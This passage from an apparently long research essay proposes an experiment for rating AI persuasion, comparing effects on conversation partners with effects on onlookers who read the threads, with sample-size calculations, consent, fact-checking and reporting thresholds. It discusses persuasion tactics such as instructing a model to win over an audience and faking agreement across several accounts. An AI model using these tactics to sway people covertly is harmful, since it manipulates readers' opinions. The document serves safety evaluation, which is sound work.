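The case for using simulated readers is the evidence that they can predict which experiments will have larger effects. *The threat of analytic flexibility in using large language models* (2025) cites a test in which GPT-4's estimates of 476 treatment effects from 70 survey experiments correlated at 0.85 with the real results. In *AI Simulations Grounded in Rich Self-Reports Increase Accuracy and Reduce Distortion* (2024), the correlation was above 0.9 across five experiments, but the simulated effects were typically about five to eight times too large.

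Simulated effects can correlate perfectly with real ones and still be too large. If three messages really move people by 1, 2 and 3 points and the simulated effects are 6, 12 and 18, the correlation is perfect, but every effect is six times too large. An evaluator could safely divide by six only if they already knew the size of the error, which requires testing people. The simulated Americans in the study by Guo and colleagues similarly overstated the benefit of a misinformation briefing.

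Forecasting across different experiments is also easier than choosing between similar replies to one post, which is closer to what Pohl's and Chen's teams tested. Simulated readers are therefore best suited to rough screening. They could help cut a hundred draft replies to twenty by removing those that are incoherent or miss the point. The human study should also include a few randomly chosen rejected drafts to check whether the screening discards persuasive ones.

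Simulated participants can also help test a questionnaire. *UnexpectedParrots* (2026) examines the models' reasoning to see whether simulated people from different groups understood a question the same way. A mistake at this stage does little harm, because real participants answer the final version.

Simulated societies can help researchers decide which variables to separate in a human experiment. In Usman and Williamson (2026), *Peer-Voted LLM-Agent Stress Tests Find Feed-Induced Lexical Convergence*, either one or four hostile accounts tried to influence groups of 12 simulated users, who saw the same number of hostile posts in both cases. Four accounts were not reliably more influential than one. The researchers say their effect sizes don't predict effects on people, but the design shows why a human test should vary the number of accounts separately from the number of hostile posts people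 see.

Evaluators can also combine real and simulated answers, using the real ones to correct the simulation's bias. How much this helps depends on how well each simulated reader predicts the matching person's answers. In *Digital Twins are Funhouse Mirrors* (2025), a large test of simulated copies of real people, the average correlation between the copies' answers and the people's answers was 0.20. At that level, the simulated answers could remove at most 0.20² = 4% of the variance in an estimate based on human answers, which is about as useful as recruiting 4% more people.

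Evaluators should not report a simulated effect as an effect on people, or use it to decide how many participants to recruit. The number of participants needed is inversely proportional to the square of the effect size, so if the simulation overstates the effect fivefold, the study needs 25 times as many participants as planned. Developers also should not judge a model safe because simulated onlookers barely changed their views, since telling the simulating model to act as an observer can by itself lower the persuasion it predicts.

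## A proposed experiment that measures partners and onlookers together

A two-stage experiment could compare people who argue with an AI to people who read the same exchange. In the first stage, volunteers would argue with an AI or a skilled human. In the second, new volunteers would read the resulting threads. Researchers have already tried most parts of this design separately, so the proposal mainly combines existing methods.

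The yoked design comes from research on learning. In *Constructing Knowledge from Dialog in an Intelligent Tutoring System*, Craig, Driscoll and Gholson (2004) had some college students talk with a computer tutor while others watched recordings of earlier sessions. Test scores rose by 1.86 standard deviations among the students who talked and by 1.12, about 60% as much, among those who watched. People trying to learn may respond differently from people whose opinions are being challenged, so we can't assume the same ratio for persuasion.

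Outsiders can also follow a written exchange between strangers. In *Idiosyncratic but not opaque*, Boyce, Prystawski and colleagues gave people transcripts of an online game in which players described abstract shapes to one another. The readers picked the right shape out of 12 about 62% of the time, compared with 8% for guessing, though the original players did better. In earlier studies that the researchers review, outsiders understood more when they followed a conversation in order and from the beginning. Onlookers in the proposed experiment should therefore read whole threads rather than extracts.

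### Stage one: making the threads

Stage one would follow the design of the 2026 experiments by Hackenburg and colleagues. Each partner would rate a policy on three items from 0 to 100 and write a short opening post about it. A computer would then randomly assign the partner to an AI or a skilled human who argues against the post, or to a control conversation on a neutral subject. After two to ten turns, the partner would rate the policy again. Because partners write their posts before the assignment, the AI and the humans would face equally difficult posts on average.

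Hackenburg's team disabled copying and pasting so human persuaders couldn't submit AI-written text, and didn't tell partners whether they were talking with a person or a machine. Both rules are worth keeping in the new experiment, but its partners would have to know that strangers will read the exchange, which might make them more reluctant to concede. The partners' results would therefore apply to public arguments rather than private chats.

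Researchers should choose threads for stage two at random instead of picking the liveliest. In Sasaki and Inaba's experiment, an AI's refusal to concede weakened persuasion, so a sample with too many concessions could make the persuader look more persuasive than it is.

### Stage two: reading the threads

Stage two uses the before-and-after reading task from Pohl and colleagues. Half of their participants saw each statement in a negated form, as a check on people who tend to agree with whatever they read. In the new experiment, a computer would randomly assign each onlooker to one of six kinds of thread. The ratings below are invented, and higher ratings mean more support for the bus lanes.

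| What onlookers read | Average rating afterwards |
|---|---|
| An unrelated thread about gardening | 50 |
| The resident's opening post alone | 46 |
| The post and the exchange with a skilled human | 49 |
| The post and the exchange with an AI | 52 |
| The same AI exchange, followed by a human rebuttal | 48 |
| The post and an exchange with an AI told to persuade the audience | 54 |

The post lowers support by 4 points (50 − 46), and the exchange with the AI raises it by 6 (52 − 46). An evaluator who compared the AI thread only with the gardening thread would find a rise of 2 points and underestimate the AI's effect. The rebuttal removes 4 of the AI's 6 points.

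The group that reads only the post is modeled on the milk experiment, and the rebuttal is modeled on Schmid and Betsch's debates. The unrelated thread serves the same purpose as the neutral conversation in stage one.

In half the threads, the resident would support the lanes and the AI would oppose them. Researchers would reverse the ratings from these threads so that a positive effect always means movement towards the persuader's side, as Velez and colleagues did in their chatbot experiment.

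The AI's replies may be five times as long as the human's, so any difference in how persuasive they are could come from length as well as skill. Adding an AI limited to human length, as Hackenburg and colleagues did, would show how much length matters to people who only read.

### Four differences in one subtraction

Suppose the AI moves its partners by 12 points, compared with a neutral conversation, while its replies move onlookers who are free to scroll past by only 1.5. The gap is

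partner effect − onlooker effect = 12 − 1.5 = 10.5 points

Partners and these onlookers differ in at least four ways, so we can't attribute the whole 10.5-point difference between them to talking with the AI.

Partners interact by writing, objecting and asking questions. Research on people who argue a case themselves suggests that this can affect persuasion. *Cognitive Consequences of Forced Compliance* (Festinger and Carlsmith, 1959) describes experiments by Janis and King in which people who had to improvise a speech against their own view moved towards the speech's position more than comparison groups did. *The Open-Mindedness of the Counterattitudinal Role Player* (Greenwald, 1969) lists possible reasons, including that people more readily accept arguments they come up with themselves.

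The resident, however, is defending an existing opinion, which may have the opposite effect. Greenwald told students they would have to write an essay on whether college education should be general or specialised, then asked them to judge arguments for each side. Students who expected to defend their own view mostly accepted the arguments that supported it and rejected the others, while those who expected to argue against it judged the two sides about evenly. Preparing to defend the post might therefore make a partner harder to persuade than someone who is only reading.

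The AI answers the partner's objections, and the partner can steer the conversation towards whatever they care about. An onlooker therefore sees a conversation tailored to someone else.

**Attention.** Partners have to read the replies in order to answer them. Onlookers don't.

**Prior opinion.** Every partner starts out disagreeing with the AI, whereas onlookers include supporters, opponents and people with no view. In the experiments by Hackenburg and colleagues, AI's lead over human persuaders was 8.7 points among people at the 25th percentile of initial agreement and 3.7 points among those at the 75th. Part of that difference may arise because people who already agreed had less room to move.

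Existing comparisons between conversations and single messages can't separate these differences, because the two groups saw different arguments. The results are also mixed, as Noels and colleagues note. *Can (A)I Change Your Mind?* (2025) found the two formats about equally persuasive, while the larger experiments that Hackenburg and colleagues published in 2025 found a difference.

### Removing one difference at a time

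Extra groups of onlookers can divide the gap into parts. Before stage two, each onlooker would rate the policy and choose their main concern from a short list, such as cost, deliveries or safety. The computer could then give some onlookers a thread whose partner had started with nearly the same rating and raised the same concern, and give others a thread whose partner had started with a similar rating but raised a different concern.

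*An In Vivo Study of Self-Regulated Study Sequencing in Introductory Psychology Courses* used similar matching. Some students chose the order of their practice problems, and each of the others got the order that a student with a similar test score had chosen.

The invented effects below are all for the AI's replies.

| People measured | Effect (points) | Difference from the row above | What the difference measures |
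|---|---|---|---|
| Partners | 12 | – | – |
| Onlookers with the same starting view and concern, who must read | 9 | 3 | Interaction |
| Onlookers with the same starting view but another concern, who must read | 7 | 2 | Tailoring |
| Onlookers with any starting view, who must read | 6 | 1 | Prior opinion |
| Onlookers with any starting view, who may scroll past | 1.5 | 4.5 | Attention |

The differences add up to 10.5. In this example, attention accounts for more of the gap than taking part does. In a real experiment, some differences could be negative, for instance if defending the post made partners stubborn.

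Each matched group needs a comparison group with the same starting views. For example, the experiment should compare opponents of the lanes who read a matched AI thread with opponents who read only the post.

The estimate for interaction also requires partners and matched onlookers to be the same kind of people. The researchers should recruit one pool of volunteers who agree to take either role, then randomly assign each person to argue or read. Otherwise the 3 points might partly reflect who volunteers for a debate. The other onlookers should include many people who rarely post, as in the study of Civilbot by Wang and colleagues.

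Even then, the effect could be divided in more than one way, depending on the order of the comparisons. Tailoring a reply can't make it more persuasive to an onlooker who never reads it, so tailoring would look less important if measured among people who were free to scroll past. The researchers should choose the order before collecting data and report the effect in every group.

Another group could read a matched thread after hearing that they would soon have to answer the AI. Comparing them with the other matched readers would show how much of the interaction effect comes from preparing to argue.

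### Letting people scroll past

For the free-exposure groups, the resident's post would appear in an imitation feed among posts on other subjects. Some people would see the post without replies, and others would see it with the AI's replies beneath it. Nobody would have to open the thread or stay on the page for a minimum time. The software would record how far each person scrolled.

People who choose to open a thread may respond to it differently from everyone else. *Persuading the Enemy*, a study of partisan news, addresses this by combining free choice and forced exposure in one experiment. In a bus lane experiment using this method, all participants would first say which of several threads they would open. They would then be randomly assigned either to choose freely or to read a particular thread.

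Suppose forced reading moves people by 6 points on average, and a quarter of them would have opened the thread anyway. If that quarter responds like everyone else, the average effect on the whole audience is 1.5 points. But perhaps the people who would open it already have firm views about bus lanes and move by only 3 points, while the rest move by 7. The forced average is still 6, because (0.25 × 3) + (0.75 × 7) = 6. The effect on the audience is now half as large:

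0.25 × 3 = 0.75 points

People may misjudge what they would open. *Design, Identification, and Sensitivity Analysis for Patient Preference Trials* (Knox, Yamamoto and colleagues) provides methods for calculating the range of effects compatible with the data and for testing how much the result depends on the assumption about choices. If the range is wide, the researchers should report it instead of a single figure.

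### Telling the AI to persuade the audience

In the ordinary AI condition, researchers would instruct the model to change the partner's mind. In another condition, they would instruct it to persuade the people who will read the thread later, even if the partner never concedes. A larger experiment could give the skilled humans the same two instructions.

Research on conversation gives some reason to expect the replies to differ. In *Coordinating Beliefs in Conversation* (Wilkes-Gibbs and Clark, 1992), students described odd shapes to one partner, then to another. The second pair took 70 seconds to arrange the shapes if the second partner had sat beside the speaker as a silent member of the first conversation, 128 seconds if that partner had watched and heard everything from another room, and 196 seconds if that partner was new.

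The speaker used more words with the person in the other room than with the silent member, though both had the same information. The groups were small, and some came from different universities, but speakers seem to rely less on shared understanding with someone who was outside the conversation. An AI writing for onlookers might similarly explain points the resident already knows, or bring up concerns the resident never raised.

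The two instructions could rank differently for partners and onlookers, as in this invented example.

| The AI's instructions | Effect on partners (points) | Effect on onlookers who must read (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Persuade the partner | 12 | 6 |
| Persuade the audience | 5 | 8 |

If researchers measured only partners, they would judge the second AI less than half as persuasive as the first, although it persuades onlookers more. The researchers should forbid insults under both instructions, since a model could try to win over the audience by humiliating the partner.

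### What to measure

Attitude should be the main outcome. Partners and onlookers would answer the same three items before and after, so the effects on both groups would be on the same scale.

**Perceived majority view** needs a separate question, such as "What percentage of people in this city support the bus lanes?" An onlooker's own rating might stay at 50 while their guess about the city rose from 40% to 55%. Wang and colleagues cite research suggesting that public replies to hate speech can weaken the impression that most people tolerate it. A proper survey of the city would show whether the thread had made people's guesses more or less accurate.

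**Willingness to speak or share** can be measured with the weighted sharing score from Costello and colleagues' conspiracy experiments. Onlookers should write their draft after rating the policy, because writing it could change their opinion.

**A real action** could be signing a genuine petition or, as in Hackenburg's donation experiment, giving away part of a £1 bonus. Here the donation would go to a group campaigning for or against the lanes. An action takes effort or money, so it is a better test than a statement of intent, although a small donation is still very different from a vote.

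**A follow-up after about a month** would repeat the attitude items and the question about the majority. In the 2025 experiments by Hackenburg and colleagues, 36 to 42% of the effect of talking with GPT-4o remained after a month. In a separate test by Velez and colleagues, people discussed social media with a chatbot that presented it favourably. The effect fell from 0.168 standard deviations to 0.101 three weeks later, so about 60% remained. Neither study shows how long an effect on onlookers lasts.

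The researchers should publish their main outcome and planned comparisons before collecting data. Five independent tests of effects that don't exist, each with a 5% chance of a false positive, would have a 23% chance of producing at least one (1 − 0.95⁵).

### How many people

The number of people needed depends mainly on the smallest effect the experiment should detect. For two groups of equal size, the number per group is

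n = 2(1.96 + 0.84)² ÷ d²

Here d is the standardised effect. The 1.96 limits the chance of a false alarm to 5%, and the 0.84 gives an 80% chance of detecting an effect of size d if it exists. For d = 0.1, which is 2.5 points on a scale with a standard deviation of 25,

n = 2 × 7.84 ÷ 0.01 ≈ 1,570

Knowing how people answered beforehand reduces this number, because much of the variation in final ratings comes from opinions people already held. Walters, Jacques and colleagues (2019), in *Sample size estimation for randomised controlled trials with repeated assessment*, give the adjustment as 1 − ρ², where ρ is the correlation between the ratings before and after. If ρ is 0.8,

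n = 1,568 × (1 − 0.8²) ≈ 565

That correlation is an assumption. Walters and colleagues calculated 464 correlations from 20 medical trials and found an average of 0.50, with lower values when the measurements were further apart in time. At 0.50, each group would need about 1,180 people. Opinions rated twice in one session probably correlate more strongly than answers to health questionnaires given months apart, but a pilot study should test this.

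Asking for an opinion beforehand might also make people stick to it or guess the purpose of the study. *Increasing Precision in Survey Experiments Without Introducing Bias*, by Clifford, Sheagley and Piston, tested this in six studies and found that asking beforehand made estimates much more precise with little or no bias. A later paper, *Repeated measure designs in survey experiments*, notes that all six used convenience samples of fairly experienced survey takers. The new experiment could skip the first rating for some randomly chosen people and check whether the AI's effect on them differed.

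Several comparisons would need larger groups:

- **The gap between partners and onlookers.** Each effect has its own comparison group and its own random error. Detecting a gap of 0.1 therefore takes about twice as many people per group as detecting an effect of 0.1.
- **Free exposure.** If only a quarter of people read the thread and they respond like everyone else, the average effect is a quarter as large, which requires 16 times as many people. A forced effect of 0.24 would become 0.06, and detecting that would take about 1,570 people per group even with the first rating.
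- **A petition.** Detecting a rise in signatures from 10% to 12% would take about 3,800 people per group.
- **The follow-up.** If an effect of 0.1 shrank to 0.04 after a month and ρ fell to 0.5, each group would need about 7,350 people.

An experiment with several hundred people per group could therefore measure immediate changes in attitude well, but could easily miss small effects on actions or small lasting effects. A result near zero on either should come with its confidence interval, so nobody mistakes it for proof of safety.

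### Readers who share a thread

These calculations treat every reader as independent, but twenty people who read the same thread respond to the same strengths and mistakes. If one thread contains an unusually good argument, all twenty ratings may shift in the same direction. Statisticians call this clustering and measure it with the intraclass correlation, the share of the variation in ratings that comes from differences between threads.

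With m readers per thread, the required number of people grows by

1 + (m − 1) × intraclass correlation

For 20 readers and a correlation of 0.02, this is

1 + 19 × 0.02 = 1.38

So each group needs about 565 × 1.38 ≈ 780 people, spread over 39 threads. *Problem-solving in caregiver-counselling (PLiP Study)*, a medical trial, made the same correction for caregivers who shared a counsellor. Six caregivers per counsellor and a correlation of 0.138 raised the planned size of each group from 52 people to 88.

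Using more threads with fewer readers each makes the experiment more efficient.

| Readers per thread | Multiply by | People per group | Threads per group |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 1.38 | 780 | 39 |
| 10 | 1.18 | 670 | 67 |
| 5 | 1.08 | 610 | 122 |

Stage one would produce hundreds of threads anyway, but someone has to check each one for false claims and write a rebuttal. Twenty readers per thread balances that work against the cost of recruiting more readers.

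The figure of 780 also assumes that 0.02 describes the ratings after adjustment for people's earlier opinions. The adjustment removes differences between people but not differences between threads. If threads account for 2% of the variation in the unadjusted ratings, they account for

0.02 ÷ 0.36 ≈ 0.056

of what remains. The multiplier then becomes about 2.06, and each group needs about 1,160 people. A pilot with a few dozen threads would give a rough idea of which figure is closer.

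The analysis must also account for clustering. Hackenburg and colleagues used a statistical model that allowed for differences between persuaders and between participants. The stage-two model would allow for differences between threads, because otherwise one excellent thread could be mistaken for evidence that the AI is persuasive in general.

Stage two would have eight groups of onlookers who must read, counting the three kinds of match as separate groups, and two groups who may scroll past. With 780 people in each of the first eight and about 2,170 in each of the other two, it would need roughly 10,600 onlookers. If each took 15 minutes and earned £12 an hour, the rate Hackenburg's team paid, their wages would total about £32,000. Partners, persuaders and recruitment fees would cost extra, as would the larger groups needed to measure the partner–onlooker gap. The 2025 experiments were still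 much larger, with about seven times as many participants.

### Consent

Everyone would agree to take part beforehand, unlike the Reddit users in the Zurich experiment. Partners need to give permission for the conversation and then, after rereading it, for strangers to see it, because they might have mentioned an illness or an employer without thinking about later readers. The researchers should remove such details and let partners withdraw the thread.

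Onlookers would learn at the start that they may read one-sided or misleading arguments, some of them written by AI. They wouldn't learn which threads those are until the end, because knowing earlier could change the result. No persuader, human or AI, should invent a personal history. A separate experiment could study false identities, but including them here would mix their effect with that of the arguments.

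Finished threads also need protection, because transcripts often contain personal data and someone could use transcripts labelled with their persuasive effects to train a more persuasive model. Hackenburg and colleagues published 24 example conversations but kept the rest private, under a UK AI Security Institute policy. The new experiment could show threads to participants and publish the ratings without releasing the threads alongside them.

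### False claims

An AI that makes dozens of claims will probably get some wrong, and participants can't be relied on to notice. In the 2026 experiments, the share of a persuader's claims that were inaccurate barely correlated (0.05) with people's sense that their partner had lied or made things up.

The researchers could instruct every persuader to use only accurate claims, then check each thread before any onlooker sees it. Hackenburg's team used software that extracted claims and searched the web for evidence, and a person could review whatever the software flagged. If a thread contains a dangerous claim, it would be better to drop the thread and leave its partner out of the comparison with onlookers than to edit out the false sentence. Editing would break the yoked design, because onlookers would no longer read what the partner read. If false claims are persuasive, dropping these threads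 could make the AI's effect look smaller, so the researchers should report how many they removed and how much those partners had changed their views.

### Debriefing

At the end, participants should learn who wrote the replies, what the experiment was testing and which claims were wrong. A general warning that some content was misleading wouldn't be enough, since people may not know which claims it refers to.

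Debriefing participants immediately could change their follow-up answers, but waiting until the month-long follow-up ends would leave people believing false claims in the meantime. The researchers could correct factual errors straight away by giving every group, including the control group, the same fact sheet. They would withhold only the authorship of the replies and the experiment's full purpose until after the follow-up. The follow-up would then measure the effects that remain after a correction, a narrower question than how long an uncorrected argument's effects last.

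Debriefing may not undo an effect, because people can accept that a figure was wrong and still keep the opinion it helped to form. A short fact sheet may also do much less than the corrective conversation that Costello and colleagues used. The new experiment should therefore measure opinions again after the debriefing. If the AI group averages 52 before the debriefing and 51 after it, while the group that read only the post stays at 46, then 5 points of the AI's 6-point effect remain.

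If those points came from accurate arguments about bus lanes, participants have changed their minds for reasons they can still examine, and there may be nothing to undo. If they came from false claims, the researchers should stop recruiting until they have improved the correction. A pilot would reveal this problem while only a few people were affected. Choosing local policies over vaccines or an imminent election also limits the harm, and if the AI argues each side equally often, the experiment is less likely to shift opinion in one direction overall.

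### Are survey threads too artificial?

Participants know they are in a study, and the other users are strangers. Velez and colleagues found a gap between assigned and ordinary chatbot use, which shows how much such conditions can matter.

The forced-reading groups show what an argument does to someone who reads it, which allows a fair comparison of models, instructions and rebuttals. They aren't meant to predict what happens on X. The free-exposure groups give a better estimate for a real audience, but it's probably still too high, because people paid to look at a feed may read more of it than they would at home. The imitation feed could also miss effects that make public arguments stronger, such as a friend's approval or daily repetition. The first version of the experiment should show the same number of likes in every group and leave the effects of likes and of inoculating readers for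 a later version.

A field test could reduce the artificiality without giving up consent. Researchers could recruit members for private Reddit groups like those run by Oswald and colleagues, tell them that some accounts may be AI, and randomly assign whole groups to have an AI account or not. Surveys before and after would measure how silent members' views changed in a forum they had chosen to visit. The test would need many groups, because people in the same forum influence one another. The two-stage experiment is therefore the more practical place to start.

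## From a measured effect to a capability rating

The two-stage experiment would show how far an AI's replies move the average reader. A capability rating is a broader statement about the model, such as that it could shift public opinion more than existing methods can. To get from one to the other, an evaluator has to consider the size of the audience:

total shift = people served the argument × share who read it × average effect on a reader

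A platform serves an argument to someone when it puts the argument on their screen. The result is in person-points, where one person-point is one person moving one point on a scale from 0 to 100. Chen, Kalla and colleagues (2025), in *A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose*, similarly divide persuasion into receiving a message and accepting it, and note that most AI studies measure only acceptance.

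### A worked example

In this invented example, the AI account moves the resident by 10 points. X serves the thread to 2,000 other people, 20% of them read it, and each reader moves by an average of 0.5 points:

2,000 × 0.20 × 0.5 = 200 person-points

The onlookers' total is 20 times the resident's 10 person-points, so a test that measured only the resident would miss about 95% of the shift.

Audience size depends much more on the platform, topic and operator than on the model. The same reply could reach 44 people in one thread and 100,000 in another. A rating should therefore be based on the effect per reader, with totals given only for stated audiences.

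The effect per reader is also uncertain, because people in a study know they are being paid to read. Chen and colleagues asked 12 academics and campaign professionals what share of a video advertisement's effect in a survey experiment would remain in the real world. The median answer was 14%, and the answers ranged from 1% to 60%. Applying those figures to the 200 person-points gives 28, with a range from 2 to 120. The experts were judging unskippable YouTube advertisements, so their discount may not suit a text thread. It may also include some inattention that the 20% already accounts for.

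### Estimates and upper bounds

If ratings have a standard deviation of 25 points, an effect of 0.5 points is a standardised effect of 0.02. Detecting it would take about 39,200 people per group, by the formula in the previous section. Two groups would cost about £235,000 at £3 per person. Asking for people's opinions beforehand could reduce each group to about 14,100.

Much smaller effects could still matter. The onlookers' total would equal the resident's if each reader moved by only

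10 ÷ (2,000 × 0.20) = 0.025 points

Detecting an effect that small would take about 15.7 million people per group, or 5.6 million with earlier ratings. No study that large is practical, so no experiment can show that an AI's total effect on a large audience is smaller than its effect on one partner.

An evaluation should therefore report an upper bound as well as an estimate. Suppose the experiment has 780 onlookers per group, as in the previous section's plan, and finds an effect of 0.5 points. The 95% confidence interval would run from about −1.25 to 2.25. For this audience, the upper end gives

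2,000 × 0.20 × 2.25 = 900 person-points

An evaluator who reported only "no significant effect" would hide the fact that the data are compatible with a total 90 times the partner's.

This bound assumes that people who choose to open the thread respond like those who were made to read it. The free-exposure groups avoid that assumption because they measure the average effect on everyone served, but they give a less precise bound. With 2,170 people per group and an estimate of 0.1 points, the upper end would be about 1.15 points, or 2,300 person-points across the 2,000 people.

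With enough people, researchers can rule out all but very small average effects. *A 2 million-person, campaign-wide field experiment* (Aggarwal, Allen and colleagues, 2023) studied an $8.9 million online advertising campaign against Donald Trump in the 2020 American election. The campaign changed turnout by an estimated −0.06 percentage points (95% confidence interval −0.30 to 0.17). An equivalence test, which checks whether an effect is smaller than a chosen limit, ruled out an average change of more than a third of a point in either direction.

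Even so, the interval runs from about 5,100 fewer voters to 2,900 more among the 1.7 million people assigned to see the advertisements. The average may also hide opposite effects. Turnout rose by an estimated 0.4 percentage points among people leaning towards Biden and fell by 0.3 among those leaning towards Trump, though the evidence for that difference was fairly weak.

A statistical upper bound accounts only for chance variation, not for what the model would do with better instructions. In November 2025, Chen, Kalla and Le (2026), in *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models*, tested four models with two prompts. When simply told to persuade, GPT-5 raised agreement with its side by 20.4 percentage points, the most of the four models. When told to rely on information, it raised agreement by 11.0 points, the least of the four. The estimates were imprecise,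 but an evaluator who tried only the second prompt could have badly underrated GPT-5.

### Why the sum can mislead

The sum doesn't account for opposing arguments. If an equally persuasive account on the other side reached the same readers, their effects might cancel out. Competition can also make each new argument less effective, because people have already heard the case.

*The Minimal Persuasive Effects of Campaign Contact in General Elections* (Kalla and Broockman, 2018) combined 49 field experiments on campaign contact, such as mail, phone calls and visits. Its best estimate of the effect on which candidate Americans choose in general elections was zero. Contact months before the election often persuaded people, but the effect faded before election day, and the same methods usually stopped working close to the vote.

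Kalla and Broockman suggest that the effect is zero because, by election day, voters have heard most of the arguments they care about and can rely on party labels. Opponents cancelling out each message would not explain it, since the experiments randomly assigned individuals and an opposing campaign would not have known whom to answer. Kalla and Broockman did find meaningful effects in primaries and ballot measures, where party labels don't guide the choice. A dispute over bus lanes is more like a ballot measure, so the zero may not apply to it.

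Adding up the effects of separate threads can overstate the total when the same people read them. Ten threads served 2,000 times each may reach the same 2,000 people. If 400 of them read every thread, and each thread moves each reader by half a point, the total is 2,000 person-points. But if the first thread moves them by half a point and each later one moves them half as far as the one before, the ten together move each reader by about 1 point, for a total of about 400 person-points.

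Aggarwal and colleagues studied a campaign that showed each person an average of 754 advertisements over eight months and did not detectably change average turnout. They did not measure vote choice, so the advertisements may still have changed some opinions. In the eight-week chatbot experiment, Velez and colleagues found that the effect did not clearly grow from week to week, although many participants had few exposures or none.

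**Faked agreement.** Several accounts that appear to agree could persuade people more than the sum of their separate effects. *Multi-Agent Consensus as a Cognitive Bias Trigger in Human-AI Interaction* (2026) reports that, on factual questions, people changed their opinions faster and further when a majority of AI agents agreed than when agreement spread gradually. The difference was 0.68 to 1.06 standard deviations. People relied less on agreement among the agents when stating preferences, so faked agreement may have less effect in disputes about values.

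Using many accounts may also weaken people's resistance to AI. In *AI agents reshape consensus formation in human groups* (2026), people were less willing to adopt a description from a partner they thought was an AI, but they were less reluctant when AI agents made up a large share of the group. Both experiments studied people interacting with the agents. In the mock television debates described earlier, outnumbering a science denier didn't protect the audience, so evaluators should test a group of accounts directly instead of multiplying the effect of one account.

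The sum also covers only the people who read the thread. In the network model by Tsirtsis and colleagues, small shifts could grow as people influenced one another. If that happened, the sum would be too low.

**Decisions.** Small shifts may change nobody's decision. Suppose the 400 readers' ratings are spread evenly from 0 to 100, and people sign a petition for the bus lanes if their rating is above 50. Moving everyone up by 0.5 points would produce about two more signatures:

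400 × 0.5 ÷ 100 = 2

A half-point shift would change no decisions if no reader started within half a point of 50. A large shift can also leave a decision unchanged, since the resident might move from 30 to 40 and still not sign.

The evaluator should therefore report how many more people changed sides or acted in the treatment group than in the control group. For the stealth chatbot, Velez and colleagues estimated a shift of 1 percentage point in a hypothetical vote, with a 95% confidence interval from −1.6 to 3.7.

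### What to compare the model with

A shift of 0.5 points means little without a comparison. Three yardsticks would answer different questions.

| Yardstick | What it would tell a developer | What it would tell a regulator |
|---|---|---|
| Skilled human writers | Whether the model can do more than people an operator could hire | Whether the model adds to a danger that already exists |
| The previous model | Whether a new release needs stronger safeguards | How quickly the capability is growing |
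| Cost per person-point | Whether to limit cheap, automated use | Who could now afford a campaign |

Human ability changes slowly, which makes it a fairly stable standard of comparison. In 2025, Chen and colleagues found that Claude 3.5 and 3.7 Sonnet were about as persuasive as videos made by people, including real campaign advertisements. In the first experiment of the 2026 paper, four newer models raised support for cheaper college tuition for undocumented immigrants by an average of 20.3 percentage points, compared with 13.5 for a campaign video. Unlike the video, the models held conversations, so the comparison doesn't separate the effect of using AI from the effect of conversation.

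The result also depends on which humans the evaluator chooses. Hackenburg and colleagues made 318 estimates for individual human persuaders, and none exceeded the average for unrestricted AI. The best human estimate was 9.9 points, 4.0 below the AI average. This makes it unlikely that the human average concealed a few people who were more persuasive than the AI, but the estimates only cover persuading a conversation partner. To test whether the same holds for onlookers, the evaluator would need to compare threads written by people with threads written by AI.

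Linch rates persuasion in the broad sense, on a scale from the median person to clearly superhuman. But if a model beat professional debaters in written threads, that result would justify a rating only for written threads.

Comparing each model with the previous one is cheaper, but a series of small gains could go unnoticed. If five releases in a row each added 0.4 points, each gain might look too small to cause alarm, but together they would total 2 points. Developers should therefore also keep one older model as a fixed reference. This is easy in studies of onlookers, because researchers can store the older model's threads and show them to new readers alongside the latest model's. They would have to replace threads on outdated subjects.

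Cost matters because a model that is no more persuasive than its predecessor but ten times cheaper could still have a larger total effect. Chen and colleagues estimated in 2025 that persuading one voter cost $48 to $74 with a chatbot and $100 with advertisements. One chatbot estimate came from spending $199.74 on social media advertisements, which attracted 55 conversations. With about 5 cents of computing each, a conversation cost $3.68. If one in twenty changed a vote, each vote cost

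$3.68 ÷ 0.05 ≈ $74

The advertising estimate started from $50 per 1,000 views and an effect of 5 percentage points in a survey experiment. Chen and colleagues then assumed that real advertisements would be only 1% as effective, the lowest of the experts' answers, but they did not reduce the chatbot's effect at all. With the experts' median of 14%, advertisements would cost about $7 per vote:

$50 ÷ 1,000 ÷ (0.05 × 0.14) ≈ $7

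Chen and colleagues acknowledge that the two assumptions differ. The ranking depends so heavily on them that a regulator should ask for a range of costs.

Cost per vote also doesn't measure how many votes a method could gain in total. Chen and colleagues estimated that reaching all 110,000 American users of the survey site Prolific with a chatbot would gain 5,500 votes, while a month of YouTube advertisements could reach 42 million people and gain 21,000 votes. An AI account that replies under popular posts doesn't have to attract its own audience, so its costs could differ greatly from a chatbot's.

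### A short report

A developer could report the results in a table like this one, with invented figures and 95% confidence intervals in brackets.

| Item | Result |
|---|---|
| Model and instructions | Model B, safeguards off; the best of six prompts from a pilot |
| Threads | 39, on four local policies; three others dropped for dangerous false claims |
| Effect on partners | 10 points (8 to 12) |
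| Effect on onlookers who must read | 0.5 points (−1.25 to 2.25) |
| Effect on onlookers who may scroll past | 0.1 points (−0.95 to 1.15) |
| Effect on onlookers who also read a rebuttal | 0.1 points (−1.65 to 1.85) |
| Effect after a month | 0.2 points (−2.3 to 2.7) |
| Lead over skilled humans, among onlookers | 0.2 points (−1.55 to 1.95) |
| Lead over the previous model, among onlookers | 0.1 points (−1.65 to 1.85) |
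| Total for 2,000 people served, if 20% read | 200 person-points; upper bound 900 |
| Cost of writing one thread | 5 cents |

The report should also give the results for people's guesses about the majority view, and for signatures or donations.

Before seeing any data, the developer should set a limit, say 1 point, for the effect on onlookers who must read the arguments. If the whole confidence interval lies below 1, this result needs no closer study. If the whole interval lies above 1, the developer should run a field test with consenting participants and review the model's safeguards before release. In the table, the interval includes 1, so the experiment needs more people to settle the question.

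If the true effect is zero, the experiment needs about 4,870 people per group, allowing for readers who share a thread, to have an 80% chance that the upper end of the interval falls below 1 point. If the true effect is 0.5 points, it needs four times as many. The choice of 1 point is partly political, because it depends on how much influence a society will tolerate, and regulators may want to set it themselves.

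Some other results should trigger closer study even if the average effect is below the limit:

- The model clearly out-persuades skilled humans among onlookers.
- Telling it to persuade the audience makes it much more effective with onlookers, even if it becomes less effective with partners.
- Much of its effect survives a good rebuttal or lasts for a month.
- Misleading threads persuade onlookers as well as accurate ones do.
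- Onlookers' guesses about the majority view move away from the truth, even though their own opinions don't change.

A report with this many comparisons will sometimes produce a false alarm. A comparison that sets off a trigger should therefore be repeated with new threads and new readers before anyone changes the model's rating.

### The case against adding the test

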